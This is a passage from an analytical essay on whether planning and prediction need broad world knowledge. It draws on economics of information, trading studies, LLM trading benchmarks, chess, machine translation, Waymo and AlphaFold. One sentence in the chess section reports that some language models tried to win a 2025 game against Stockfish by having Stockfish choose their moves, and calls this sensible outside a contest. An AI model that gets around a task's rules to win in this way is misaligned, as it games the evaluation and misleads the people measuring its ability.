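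Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's historical examples are more concrete. In the 1980s, the biscuit chain Mrs. Fields had a central system that told each shop when to mix dough, when to bake and when to hand out free samples. Walmart linked its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and central staff decided what each store would stock. These are impressive cases of central planning, but they came long before modern AI and took place inside firms that still bought and sold at market prices. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also accept that AI can fail on rare situations with little data and that local decisions may be better in turbulent times, and both concerns apply to an export ban.

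Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, replies that the same technology could instead move decisions away from headquarters. Headquarters also has tacit knowledge, about marketing and supply chains, and AI could give that knowledge to a café owner, who would then no longer need the franchise. Goldfarb also questions whether a model of a firm supports conclusions about Hayek and socialism.

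The best argument on Hayek's side is that some knowledge doesn't exist until somebody takes a risk. In the Cosmos Institute's example, Sony's market research found no demand for a tape player that couldn't record. Akio Morita launched the Walkman anyway in 1979, and it created much of the demand the surveys had missed. A planner with every survey would still not have known that people would buy it. *On the feasibility of technosocialism* (Boettke and Candela, 2023) likewise argues that better computation can't replace discovery through competition. The AI company Thinking Machines applied Hayek's argument to AI in July 2026. In a passage that the blogger DBx (2026) quotes from the *Wall Street Journal*, the company describes productive knowledge as "tacit, local, fleeting, and held privately", and warns that a centralised intelligence would face the same problem as a central planner.

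An AI planner might still acquire such knowledge by launching products and learning from the failures, as Sony did. But it would have to spend real money and wait for real customers, so greater intelligence wouldn't remove the need for trials. The Cosmos Institute essay makes a stronger but less convincing claim, that AI can't escape human judgement even in principle because people always decide what to record. The essay concedes that self-driving cars have learned a skill that was long a standard example of tacit knowledge, but replies that markets are more like social reasoning than like driving. This may well be true today, but it is a claim about how hard markets are for AI and doesn't prove that AI will always depend on human judgement.

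Simulations haven't settled the matter. In the benchmark that Fernández Salguero examines, a computer planner and a simulated market run the same invented economies of 150 industries. The planner's average loss, a combined score for failures such as unmet needs and pollution, was 0.10, against 0.31 for the market. But only the planner used a table showing what each industry needs from the others, and in a typical simulated economy, about 41% of industries had no firm. Fernández Salguero concludes that the results don't establish that planning is better. Because the planner was given its table, the benchmark also leaves out the problem that Hayek thought most important.

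If Brynjolfsson and Hitzig are right, a planner could collect much more information about the economy than Hayek thought possible. As the graded version predicts, more outside facts would be worth tracking if they were easier to collect. But the can maker would still cut its tin from 20 tonnes to 10 when the price rose to 90, with or without a record of every mine. Even the Mrs. Fields system, which was centralized, had a narrow scope. It planned each shop's day from forecasts of customer traffic and didn't need a model of the sugar harvest to do so.

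## Financial trading and the value of ever-wider information

Financial trading is probably the most favourable case for the whole-world claim. Almost any event can move a price, from a frost in Brazil to a resignation in Tokyo. Traders also get little use from well-known facts, because others have already acted on them. A shipping program can avoid a storm even if everyone has heard about it, but once everyone knows that a frost will ruin the coffee harvest, the price of coffee has already risen, and a trader who buys then gains nothing from the news. To beat the market, which means earning more than an investor without special knowledge could earn at the same risk, a trader needs an advantage that others lack.

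This seems to push traders towards facts that have less and less to do with finance. Once most coffee traders follow the weather in Brazil, an ambitious one has to learn about something else, such as insect pests or a pay dispute at the port. The graded version of the claim predicts this. But a trader who knows one small subject better than anyone else might not need to learn about another.

### Why somebody has to be paid for research

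Grossman and Stiglitz explain in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980) why prices can't reflect everything worth knowing when information costs money. If prices did, a trader could rely on them and learn nothing else. Traders who paid for research would do no better than traders who didn't, so they would stop paying. Prices would then reflect no research, and somebody could profit by doing research again.

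Their model has a safe asset and a risky one, such as a share, whose return is u = θ + ε. Any trader can find out θ by paying a cost c, but nobody can find out ε in advance. Traders who have paid buy more when θ is high, which raises the price. The others see only the price, and they can't tell whether a high price reflects a high θ or a small supply of shares, because the supply varies at random. The price therefore only partly reveals θ. As more traders pay, the price reveals more and paying becomes less worthwhile. The market settles when the traders who pay and the traders who don't are equally well off after subtracting c.

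Grossman and Stiglitz could not prove this in general, but they solved one case exactly. As long as some traders pay and others don't, the result in that case is

1 − ρ² = (e^(2ac) − 1) / n

where ρ is the correlation between the price and θ, so the left side is the share of the variation in θ that the price fails to reveal. The number a measures how much traders dislike risk, and n is the variance of θ divided by the variance of ε. Suppose n = 1, so that research can explain half of the variation in returns. If ac = 0.05, the price leaves about 10.5% of the variation in θ hidden. If research becomes ten times cheaper, it leaves only about 1% hidden.

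Cheaper research therefore puts more information into prices, but it doesn't make the traders who use it better off than the others, because in this model anyone can buy the same research. A trader can outperform the others only by learning something at a lower cost. A trader whose AI could study coffee pests at a tenth of the usual cost would have an advantage until rivals bought the same AI.

### Many bets and many subjects

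In 1989, Richard Grinold published a formula for how much a trader gains from knowing more and how much from betting more often:

information ratio = skill per bet × √(number of independent bets)

The information ratio is a trader's average return above a benchmark, such as a stock index, divided by how much that extra return varies. It equals the trader's skill, which is the correlation between forecasts and what happens, multiplied by the square root of the number of independent bets made in a year. A trader with a skill of 0.05 who makes 400 bets has a ratio of 0.05 × 20 = 1.0. A trader with a skill of 0.02 who makes 2,500 bets has the same ratio, since 0.02 × 50 = 1.0. If each bet has two equally likely results, a skill of 0.05 means being right only 52.5% of the time, and a skill of 0.02 only 51%.

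A trader can increase breadth in the formula by making more bets, without understanding more subjects. Eaton Vance's *Dispersion and Alpha Conversion* gives the example of a casino with a 2.7% edge at roulette. The casino's ratio is 0.027 on a single bet and about 27 on a million bets, even if they are all on the same wheel.

The bets also have to be independent. A trader who buys 300 stocks because he expects oil to become cheaper has really made one bet. Kraut, Michaud and Michaud (2005), in *Information Ratio of Factor Based Alpha*, show that when returns depend on factors that many stocks share, the ratio has an upper limit, however many stocks are added. Even a slight correlation between bets can matter a lot. The table compares the two traders above when their bets are independent and when every pair of bets has a correlation of 0.01.

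| | Skill per bet | Bets | Ratio if independent | Ratio if slightly connected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer, better bets | 0.05 | 400 | 1.0 | 0.45 |
| More, weaker bets | 0.02 | 2,500 | 1.0 | 0.20 |

With this correlation, the second trader can never get above 0.2, even with a million bets.

One way to find independent bets is to learn about unrelated subjects, and this breadth does raise the ratio in the formula. If a trader has a ratio of 1.0 in coffee and adds an equally good and independent business in airline shares, the combined ratio is √2, or about 1.4. Ten such subjects would give about 3.2, though the tenth adds only 0.16, much less than the second. However, a firm can get the same result by pooling the bets of ten specialists, so no one in it needs a general model of the world.

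### Counting cars from space

Traders have made money using facts from outside finance, such as the number of cars in retailers' car parks, counted from satellite images. Sam Walton, the founder of Walmart, used to fly over car parks to see how well his stores were doing. From 2011, RS Metrics sold investors daily counts of the cars outside major American retailers. Katona, Painter and colleagues (2025), in *On the Capital Market Consequences of Big Data*, studied these counts for 44 retailers and 67,078 stores between 2011 and 2017.

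For each retailer, they divided the number of cars by the number of parking spaces and compared the result with the same quarter a year earlier, using only stores with images from both years. At Target, for example, cars filled 26.4% of the spaces in the third quarter of 2016, down from 26.9% a year before. They then tested a simple trading rule of buying shares in the 25% of retailers whose car parks had filled up the most and betting against the 25% whose car parks had emptied the most. (To bet against a share, a trader borrows it, sells it and hopes to buy it back for less.) Over the three days around each retailer's earnings report, the first group gained 1.66% and the second lost 3.10%, adjusted for the usual returns on similar shares. The rule therefore earned 4.76%, and the fees for borrowing shares reduced this very little.

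This is strong evidence for the weak version of the claim, because car counts are not financial data and they improved the best plan. A retailer's sales growth in the previous quarter was still about five times as strong a predictor of its sales as the change in its car counts. But everybody already had the sales figures, so they were presumably reflected in the price, while few investors had the car counts. Information that few investors have can therefore be worth more to a trader than a stronger predictor that is already public.

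The car counts were also worth much more to large investors. Katona and colleagues estimate that the data cost hundreds of thousands of dollars a year, not counting the considerable expense of processing it. A fund that put $1 million on each side of the rule every quarter would have made about $190,000 a year, probably less than it paid for the data. With $50 million on each side, it would have made about $9.5 million, assuming its trades didn't move prices.

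Investors without the data seem to have suffered. In the days before bad reports, short sellers (traders who bet against shares) increased their bets against retailers whose car parks were emptying, while individual investors bought the same shares. After the data went on sale, individual investors' purchases also became a worse guide to the coming news. A trader, unlike a ship in a storm, can therefore be made worse off by a fact that only an opponent has. But an individual investor can avoid the loss without satellite data by not trading a retailer's shares just before it reports.

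None of this required a general model of shoppers or the economy. The trading rule used one number for each retailer, and applying it took no knowledge of shops. Alpha Architect's *The Firm Next Door* (2021) summarises another car-park study, which covered 92,668 stores belonging to 71 retailers. Institutional investors adjusted their shareholdings in line with the number of cars at stores near them. This looks like the local knowledge that Hayek described, which investors had because of their location.

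### When traders do better with less

New data can improve some forecasts and make others worse. Dessaint, Foucault and Fresard (2024) argue in *Does Alternative Data Improve Financial Forecasting?* that new sources, such as social media, mostly provide information about a company's near future. Suppose an analyst has ten hours to study a company and spends five on the next quarter and five on the next few years. If new data makes an hour spent on the next quarter more productive, she might spend seven hours on it and only three on the later years. Her short-term forecasts would improve, but her long-term ones would get worse. Dessaint and colleagues tested this in the 2021 version of the paper by comparing analysts with different exposure to social media data, and the forecasts changed as predicted.

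This is good evidence that more information can make a planner worse at part of its job, but the effect arises only because the analyst has limited time. The result supports the selective-modelling view for planners with limited attention. An AI that could study both periods thoroughly would not face the same choice, so the result provides little evidence about such a planner.

Another reason to specialise, which has less to do with time, is that knowledge about an investment can have increasing returns, as Van Nieuwerburgh and Veldkamp (2005) show in *Information Acquisition and Portfolio Under-Diversification*. An investor who learns about a company faces less risk in owning its shares, so he buys more of them, and then gains more from learning about the company. For example, research that adds one percentage point to his return is worth $1,000 a year if he owns $100,000 of the shares,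 but $10,000 if he owns $1 million. In their model, investors put part of their money into a diversified fund that they don't research, and the rest into a few closely related investments that they study carefully. Unlike the outside facts in the blood-delivery example, each extra fact about the same company can be worth more than the one before, which favours depth over breadth. But Van Nieuwerburgh and Veldkamp acknowledge in a 2009 version that the best research strategy depends on the investor's preferences and the cost of information.

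Mutual funds provide a rough test. Kacperczyk, Sialm and Zheng (2005), in *On the Industry Concentration of Actively Managed Equity Mutual Funds*, examined 1,771 American funds from 1984 to 1999. They divided the stock market into ten industries and measured each fund's concentration by

Σ (wⱼ − mⱼ)²

where wⱼ is the share of the fund's money in industry j and mⱼ is that industry's share of the whole market. If a fund has 30% in an industry that makes up 10% of the market, 10% in one that makes up 30%, and matches the market elsewhere, its score is 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08. The average score was about 0.06.

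Adjusted for risk and investment style, the returns of the more concentrated half of the funds beat the market by 1.58% a year before expenses and 0.33% after. The less concentrated half beat it by 0.36% before expenses but trailed it by 0.77% after. The concentrated funds did better mainly because they chose better stocks, even compared with others in the same industries. *Industry Concentration and Mutual Fund Performance* (2006), by the same researchers, extended the data to 2003, and the most concentrated funds still did better.

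Skilled managers may be more willing to concentrate, so narrowing a fund won't necessarily improve it. *Why are Some Diversified U.S. Equity Funds Less Diversified Than Others?*, a thesis on funds from 2003 to 2010, found that managers of concentrated funds had more uneven skills and earned extra returns in the industries they knew best. The original study also left out funds that invest in only one sector, so even its concentrated funds were fairly broad. The results suggest that a human manager gains from knowing some industries much better than others, but they don't show how a manager who knew all ten equally well would have done.

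Very simple rules can also rival elaborate ones. In 2009, the economists Victor DeMiguel, Lorenzo Garlappi and Raman Uppal compared 14 methods of choosing a portfolio on seven sets of data. None was consistently better than dividing the money equally, mainly because past returns are a poor guide to future ones. Suppose two unrelated shares return 8% and 10% a year on average, and each varies by 20 percentage points from year to year. An investor would need about 800 years of records to be reasonably confident which was better. As with the rules for comparing schools, ignoring such weak evidence can work better than relying on it, but a trader with stronger evidence can still do better than an equal split.

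High-frequency trading firms are perhaps the clearest case of success with narrow information. Their programs hold shares for seconds or less and rely heavily on the order book, which lists offers to buy and sell. If there are offers to buy 9,000 shares at the best price and to sell only 1,000, the price is more likely to rise next than to fall. A program can use this pattern without any information about what the company makes. If it made 10,000 independent bets in a day with a skill of 0.02, its information ratio for that day would be 2.

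Such a program plans in a real market against clever opponents, so a defender of the whole-world claim can't dismiss it as easily as a chess program. But its profits also depend on fast equipment, and each trade can earn only a little. It can't manage a pension fund or judge a company's prospects over ten years, which would take a different kind of information. The people who run it may need to understand exchanges, regulators and competitors, even if the program doesn't.

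### Language models as traders

Large language models are a natural test of whether breadth helps in trading, because they are trained on text about almost every subject. The main difficulty is data leakage. If a model is asked to trade shares in a simulation of 2021, its training text may report how those shares performed. A live test avoids this because nobody has yet written about the results.

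*LiveTradeBench* (Yu, Li and You, 2025) tested 21 models over 50 trading days, from 18 August to 24 October 2025. The models traded simulated money at real prices. Each day, a model received information about its holdings, recent prices and news, then divided its money among 15 large American stocks and cash. It did the same with ten contracts on Polymarket, a site where people bet on public events. A contract pays $1 if an event happens, so a price of 15 cents implies a probability of about 15%.

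All 21 models made money on stocks, with gains between 1.78% and 6.25%, but most gained less than the S&P 500 index of large American companies, which rose by roughly 5% over the same dates. A fairer comparison would be with investing equally in the same 15 stocks. The trading period was also very short, at 50 days. The value of the models' holdings varied by about 10% a year, so luck alone would typically move a 50-day return by about 4.5 percentage points, which is about the gap between the best model and the worst.

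On Polymarket, 17 of the 21 models lost money, and the worst lost 58%. GPT-4.1, the best model on stocks, lost 34%. Yu and colleagues also compared the results with the models' scores on LMArena, which ranks them by how much people like their answers. The two were almost unrelated for stocks (a correlation of 0.05), and on Polymarket the higher-ranked models tended to do slightly worse (−0.38).

The 21 models were not 21 independent tests, however, because they were trained on similar text and received the same news. On 13 October, most of them abruptly switched to betting that Russia and Ukraine would agree a ceasefire in 2025, and they didn't profit from it. Grossman and Stiglitz would lead us to expect this, because a model can't make money from even extensive information about Russia if the people who set the price have it too.

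To check whether the models were merely guessing, Yu and colleagues calculated what each model's returns would have been if it had acted several days late. The delay reduced returns on Polymarket by about 2% but made very little difference to stock returns, which even improved slightly with a two-day delay. So the news may have helped the models somewhat on Polymarket, although they still mostly lost money there. There is much less evidence that it helped them choose stocks.

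Longer tests have to use historical data. In *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?*, Li, Kim and colleagues (2025) re-examined two trading agents, FinMem and FinAgent, that had done well in short trials. FinMem's developers had reported that it gained 62% on Tesla shares in a trial of about six months, while an investor who held the shares throughout lost 20%. When Li and colleagues repeated the trial, FinMem gained 20% with one language model and 5% with another.

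They then tested the agents on data from 2004 to 2024, including companies that had since disappeared from the stock market. In one version, which chose stocks at random and covered 91 in all, holding the shares returned 6.7% a year on average, compared with 4.5% for FinAgent and −0.1% for FinMem. In another, which chose stocks whose prices had been rising, FinAgent beat holding the shares by 14% to 10%, but took much more risk for each point of return. In general, the agents took too little risk when the market rose and too much when it fell.

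Li and colleagues gave the agents only news and prices from before each decision, but the agents could still use information from their language models' training. Models of this kind were trained on text from most of the two decades. Such leakage would normally inflate the agents' results, so it is not a good explanation for their poor performance.

All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may trade better. *When Agents Trade* (2025) describes Agent Market Arena, a live test meant to run indefinitely. This would eventually separate skill from luck, but the test had been running for only two months when the paper appeared.

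The results so far show that broad knowledge isn't enough to beat the market. These studies haven't tested whether it's necessary, because none of them compared a broad model with an equally capable narrow one. A broad model might also do much better if it had information that other traders lacked, such as the car counts.

### One trader and the whole market

For a single trader, the evidence fits the selective-modelling view fairly well. The car counts, the concentrated funds and the order-book programs suggest that a trader can succeed with one good source of information and little understanding of most other things. This contradicts the strong version of the claim if "top performance" means being among the best traders in today's markets.

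The graded claim, that wider knowledge helps a trader by degrees, is easier to defend. A trader who could study every subject at almost no cost would have good reason to, because each independent advantage would raise the information ratio a little more. Ten separate programs could provide most of that benefit, but they might miss a trade that depended on combining their subjects. For example, a frost and a port strike might each have little effect on the price of coffee when European warehouses are full, but a large effect together when the warehouses are empty. None of these studies measures how much such combinations are worth, so it is unclear how large an advantage one broad trader would have over a team of specialists.

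Market prices, like Hayek's price of tin, can reflect far more than any one participant knows. In a 2008 appendix, Van Nieuwerburgh and Veldkamp show that investors want to learn about whatever others are ignoring, so even investors who start out identical end up with different information. The range of information in the market can therefore grow even if each investor knows about only a few things.

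Prices take time to absorb new information, and they never absorb all of it. Katona and colleagues found no detectable improvement, on average, in how quickly prices reflected news about retailers after the satellite data went on sale. The improvement emerged only gradually, as more investors began to use this kind of data. Grossman and Stiglitz's argument implies that some information will always stay out of the price, because traders would otherwise have no reason to collect it. Dessaint and colleagues found that analysts neglect the distant future when short-term data becomes cheap, so prices may also become less informative about the long term.

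Pricing every company, crop and currency well probably requires wide knowledge of physics, people and institutions, so the strong version of the claim is close to true of the market as a whole. But the market covers all those subjects because people trade things that depend on them, and no single trader has to know them all. An AI that replaced every trader would have to collect that knowledge itself, but one that only traded coffee could get most of it from prices other people had already worked out. Coffee is the only subject it would need to know better than they did.

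## Chess, translation and driving as earlier tests of the claim

AI researchers have often judged that a task would require general intelligence, and some of those judgements are now old enough to check. They call such a task "AI-complete", a term Fanya Montalvo coined by analogy with the NP-complete problems of computer science. A fast method for any NP-complete problem would provably give a fast method for all of them. The analogy is loose because nobody has proved that any task is AI-complete.

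AI-completeness is about the ability a task requires, whereas the whole-world claim is about the knowledge it requires. An encyclopaedia on a disk contains many facts about physics, people and institutions but has no intelligence. A clever child on a remote island has general intelligence but may never have heard of a bank. The two ideas are often linked because people usually call a task AI-complete when it seems to depend on facts from everywhere.

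If a narrow system does such a task well, both ideas are wrong about that task. Success by a broadly trained system proves neither idea, because the system may not have needed its broad training.

### Chess and the power of search

In 1958, Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote that anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual effort. Two decades later, Douglas Hofstadter guessed in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* that no program devoted only to chess could ever beat everyone. He thought a program that could beat everyone would have general intelligence, and might be bored with chess and want to talk about poetry.

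This was a reasonable guess, because no computer can play perfectly by examining every game. A typical position offers about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side gives roughly 1,000 possibilities, and 40 moves by each side give about 10¹²⁰ possible games. Claude Shannon calculated this figure in the 1940s. Human players cope by seeing which few moves are worth considering, and it was natural to think that a program would have to do the same.

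But programs became strong differently, by searching through possible moves. A chess program looks a limited number of moves ahead and scores each position it reaches, based on such things as the pieces left and the safety of the king. It then works backwards, assuming that each side will choose its best move. If one reply to a move wins the program's queen for nothing, the program can reject that move without examining the other replies. With 30 moves available in every position, looking three moves ahead for each side means scoring 729 million positions. In the best case, skipping replies in this way reduces the number to about 54,000.

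Deep Blue, an IBM computer that could examine about 200 million positions a second, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. In *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, the computer scientist Ernest Davis writes that it contained little knowledge of chess. It couldn't answer questions such as what checkmate is, or whether a bishop on a black square can ever reach a white one. Davis was writing after an earlier match, which Kasparov had won. He thought Hofstadter was still right in a deeper sense, because Kasparov had stepped back from the game, worked out where the program was weak and exploited it, which no chess program could do. General intelligence gave Kasparov a real advantage, but not enough to win the rematch.

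In a profile excerpted in Longreads' *The Man Who Would Teach Machines to Think*, Hofstadter replies that we learn nothing from Deep Blue about how people play chess. That is a fair complaint from somebody who wants to understand human thought, but the whole-world claim is about what top performance requires, and top performance in chess required very little of a model of the world.

General language models have been trained on far more material about chess than Deep Blue's designers gave it, but specialised engines were still much stronger in the 2025 experiment with Stockfish. Some of the models in that experiment tried to win by having Stockfish choose their moves. Outside a contest, that would be sensible, because a general system that can run a chess engine doesn't need to be good at chess itself.

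Chess suits specialised programs because its rules are exact, both players can see the whole board, and programs can practise against themselves, as MuZero did. Chess may not count as a real-world domain, but the episode should still make us more cautious about expert intuition. Newell, Shaw, Simon and Hofstadter knew how people play chess, and they took this as a good guide to how anything would have to play it.

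### Translation and the box in the pen

A text can be about anything, so a translator can't rely on a short list of rules. *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, 1960) illustrated the problem with a story about a boy who looks for his toy box and finds it, followed by the sentence "The box was in the pen." "Pen" can mean a writing tool or an enclosure for small children, and a translator usually has to choose between two different words. Readers choose the enclosure at once because they know roughly how big toy boxes, playpens and writing pens are. Bar-Hillel claimed that no existing or imaginable program could do the same.

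The mathematician Warren Weaver had suggested in 1949 that the meaning of any word could be determined from enough of the surrounding words. Bar-Hillel answered that this works only for an intelligent reader. He compared "The pen was in the inkstand" with "The inkstand was in the pen". The words around "pen" are the same in both sentences, so a program that only checks which words are nearby will translate "pen" the same way in both and get the second sentence wrong.

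When Bar-Hillel put this to colleagues, they asked why they couldn't just give the machine the missing knowledge. He replied that it would need a "universal encyclopedia", an idea he called "utterly chimerical". Even a very long list of facts wouldn't be enough. Anyone who knows that a room contains eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on without end. The machine would have to infer these facts when it needed them, and nobody had a serious proposal for making it do so as people do.

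Bar-Hillel admitted that he didn't know how common these sentences were, and that a whole scientific article might not contain one. But as long as they sometimes occurred, a person would have to correct the machine's output. He also warned against judging the remaining work by the progress so far. A program might eliminate nearly all of the tens of thousands of possible versions of a 20-word sentence, leaving about 80. But four words with three possible translations each are enough to produce 80 versions, and resolving those four may take far more effort than the other 16 did. Bar-Hillel (1962) went further and predicted that fully automatic translation would never approach the quality of a qualified human translator's work, even for technical texts.

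Engineers nevertheless built useful systems without an encyclopaedia. From the late 1970s, a Canadian program called METEO translated weather forecasts from English into French. It needed only a small vocabulary because forecasts repeat the same phrases. Later programs learned which words tend to go together from large collections of documents that people had already translated, such as parliamentary records. Their translations were often good enough for a reader who only wanted the gist of a foreign news story.

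Large language models, trained on text about almost every subject, then overtook these systems. The organisers of the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), which tests systems on new texts every year, subtitled their 2023 report "LLMs Are Here but Not Quite There Yet". *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reported that all but one of the entries from outside teams used language models. The best system overall was Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general model that the organisers had simply instructed to translate.

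Kocmi and colleagues also had people score professional human translations alongside the machines'. The human translations ranked first or statistically tied for first in only six of 15 language pairs. Their quality probably varied because different agencies supplied them, but Bar-Hillel's 1962 prediction has clearly failed for some languages.

It still holds for others. The human translation into Icelandic beat Gemini's by 20 points out of 100. Gemini presumably has the same information about boxes and playpens whatever language it writes in, so its main weakness was probably its Icelandic. Its broad knowledge didn't make up for knowing too little within the domain. But the human translation also took sole first place in Japanese, which has far more text to learn from, so scarce text can't be the whole explanation.

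Bar-Hillel's warning about the last few per cent has also held up well. For most passages, at least one system produced a nearly perfect translation, but even the best system for a given language often scored below 90. Kocmi and colleagues report that leading systems still had trouble with specialist terms, unusual spelling or grammar, and grammatical gender. *In the Blind* (2026) reports that annotators in the 2026 human evaluation marked more than 560,000 errors across 48 systems, some of which were weak, and rated about half of the errors as major.

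His proposal that people should correct machine translations has some support too. WMT (2026) encouraged the translators who supplied its human versions to start from a machine's draft. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) describes a ranking judged by a language model. Human corrections of machine translations had the best average rank, 1.3, while translations that people wrote from scratch averaged 13.3. General models such as GPT 5.5 came near the top and small open models near the bottom.

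That gap may reflect a bias in the judge, a language model that may give higher scores to wording close to the original. Automatic rankings had already proved misleading in 2025, when one system came first in all but one language pair but did considerably worse with human judges. It is too early to conclude from the 2026 ranking that translators who work alone are now worse than GPT 5.5.

Specialised training still helps. FAU's *Overview of the SIGTURK 2026 Shared Task* (2026) reports that a fine-tuned model with only four billion parameters beat GPT-5.2 at correcting translations in a competition on scientific texts in English and Turkish. Fine-tuned models have usually had broad training first, so this result supports specialising after general training. The models still fell well behind human experts at using the terms experts prefer.

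Bar-Hillel was right that good translation depends on facts about the world, but wrong that no machine could have them. Developers have given models something like his encyclopaedia by training them on enormous amounts of text, without writing down the facts. These evaluations did not compare Gemini with an equally large model trained on fewer subjects, so it is less clear whether good translation requires all of that text. The tests also include news, fiction, speech and social media, so almost any fact could belong to the domain, whereas METEO translated only weather forecasts and did not need facts such as the size of a playpen.

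### Driving with help from outside the car

A driverless car is a better test than a translation program because it has to plan. Its actions affect other people, who respond to them, and its mistakes can kill. Driving often appears on lists of AI-complete problems, usually because a driver may encounter anything on the road.

Waymo runs driverless taxis. To choose a path, each car has to predict where everyone nearby will be over the next few seconds. This takes a fairly narrow model of people. A pedestrian looking at a phone near the kerb may step out, and a child chasing a ball probably will. The car can predict this without modelling where the pedestrian works or why the child likes football. Its model of the law can also be narrow, since most of the law reaches it as speed limits, lane markings and rules about who goes first. The hard cases are those in which people set the ordinary rules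 aside, as when a police officer waves traffic through a red light.

The company also does much of the work outside the car. It prepares detailed maps of lanes, kerbs and traffic lights, and it chooses which areas to serve, so a car in Phoenix doesn't have to drive through a Norwegian winter. If a car can't interpret a scene, it can request help from remote staff, for example on whether a road is closed. These arrangements resemble the shipping program's four feeds, and they make the cars' record harder to assess. Even a perfect record would show only what the cars, maps and staff can do together, and the staff have a general understanding of the world.

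Waymo had driven more than 200 million miles on real roads and billions in simulation by February 2026, according to Ars Technica's *Waymo leverages Genie 3 to create a world model for self-driving cars* (2026). The real-road miles are enough to measure how often common crashes happen, but not enough to show much about the rarest and worst. American roads have about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, so average drivers would be expected to have about 2.4 deaths over 200 million miles, with about a 9% chance of none. A fleet with no deaths over that distance might therefore still be no safer than average on this measure.

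Rare situations cause a similar problem in training. If something happens once in a billion miles, the chance that it has happened even once in 200 million is about 18%. But Americans drive roughly three trillion miles a year, so it happens to somebody about 3,000 times a year. A company that wanted to replace all those drivers would have to prepare for it without having seen it.

Waymo now uses a broadly trained system to give its driving software practice. The Waymo World Model, which Waymo (2026) announced in February, generates realistic scenes, including what the car's cameras and laser sensors would record. It builds on Genie 3, a general-purpose world model from Google DeepMind. The simulated scenes include a vehicle driving the wrong way, and The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* also lists tornadoes and encounters with elephants. Waymo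 credits such scenes to the "strong world knowledge" that Genie 3 gained from a huge and varied set of videos. A spokeswoman told TTNews, which covers the transport industry, that traditional simulators are limited by the data that companies collect on the road, while the new one can simulate situations the fleet has never observed.

This is good evidence for the weak version of the whole-world claim, because videos that have nothing to do with driving seem to help engineers prepare driving software. It also fits the graded version, since Waymo sought broader data even after collecting more driving data than any person could in a lifetime. But the broad knowledge is in the simulator, and the car may learn only to stop for a large animal. The value of the practice also depends on the simulator's accuracy. If simulated elephants always walk away from cars, the software will learn to expect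 the same of real ones.

Some researchers have tried to give the driving system itself broad knowledge. In 2024, a team at Waymo described EMMA, an experimental system built on Google's general model Gemini. EMMA turns camera images into a planned path. If systems like this replace the current ones because they need less help from maps and remote staff, driving will be much more like translation as a test of the claim.

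### How much three cases can show

In these cases, specialist systems did best on tasks with a closed set of rules, and broad training helped most with handling rare events and understanding what people mean. Where neither was good enough, engineers sometimes changed the system's surroundings. A driverless train on a fenced track, with doors along the platform edge, doesn't have to predict whether a pedestrian will step out. Similarly, a crane can lift any shipping container without information about its contents, because manufacturers put the same fittings on every corner.

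This pattern is plausible, but three cases are too few to establish it, and they may not be representative. They are famous partly because well-known people made bold predictions about them, and other cases might have suggested a different pattern. Reading handwritten postcodes and filtering spam also involve human meaning, and fairly narrow programs became good at both. People tend to stop calling a task a test of intelligence once a machine can do it, so a list of tasks that still seem to need a general mind will omit many that were wrongly predicted to need one.

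The cases also differ in too many ways at once. Chess has closed rules, but it also offers unlimited practice, exact scores and harmless mistakes, and any of these might explain why specialists won. Language models were trained on a wider range of subjects than earlier translation systems, but they were also much larger and had far more text in each language. To find out which factor mattered, researchers would have to change one while holding the others fixed.

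The result also depends on the date of the comparison. In 2016, translation would have counted as a success for specialist systems, because the leading ones had learned mainly from translated documents. By 2025, it had become the clearest success for broad training. Driving could still favor either approach.

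## Scientific prediction systems as counterexamples

Scientific prediction is a cleaner test of the whole-world claim than driving, because developers have trained some of the best systems only on data from their fields. AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins, WeatherNext Cyclones predicts the paths and strength of storms, and AlphaGenome predicts what a change in DNA does inside a cell. Their training data contain no text about money, law or human motives, yet each outperforms most or all earlier methods. If the strong version of the claim covered prediction, these systems should not be possible.

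### Proteins, storms and genes

A protein is a chain of smaller molecules called amino acids, and it folds into a shape that largely determines what it does. Finding one protein's shape in a laboratory can take months or years. AlphaFold 2 predicts the shape from the protein's amino acid sequence, the sequences of related proteins and, when available, the known structures of similar proteins. According to *AI-Assisted WES Variant Interpretation in Neurodevelopmental Disorders*, AlphaFold 2 has predicted the structures of nearly all human proteins.

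Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024) introduced AlphaFold 3 in *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*. The system also predicts how proteins fit together with other molecules, including drugs. It learned from nearly all the structures laboratories had published, and it outputs a position for every atom with a confidence score for the prediction.

*Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics* (Masters, Mahmoud and Lill, 2025) reports that, on a standard test, AlphaFold 3 placed a small molecule within 2 ångströms of its true position about 81% of the time, compared with 38% for the best earlier system. Two ångströms, or two ten-billionths of a metre, is slightly more than the length of a typical chemical bond. When AlphaFold 3 was also given the place where the molecule attaches, the figure rose to over 93%, compared with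 about 60% for a traditional physics-based program. Boltz-1 and Chai-1, two newer systems that anyone can download, are about as accurate.

Traditional weather forecasting uses the equations of physics to calculate how the air will move. GenCast, a system from Google DeepMind, learns from decades of past weather instead. It takes the state of the atmosphere at two moments 12 hours apart, predicts the state 12 hours later, and uses that prediction to make the next one until it has covered 15 days. Repeating this with random variations gives an ensemble, a set of possible futures. In *GenCast*, Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and Alet (2023) compared the system with the leading physics-based one, the ensemble of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). GenCast did better on 97.4% of 1,320 measures and produced its forecasts in eight minutes.

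*Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, 2026) describes WeatherNext Cyclones, a more recent system from the same company. It was trained on ECMWF's global weather records and a database of nearly 5,000 tropical cyclones. For storms in 2023 and 2024, its five-day position forecasts were off by 230 km on average, compared with 335 km for GenCast and 370 km for ECMWF's ensemble. Forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center started using it during the 2025 season.

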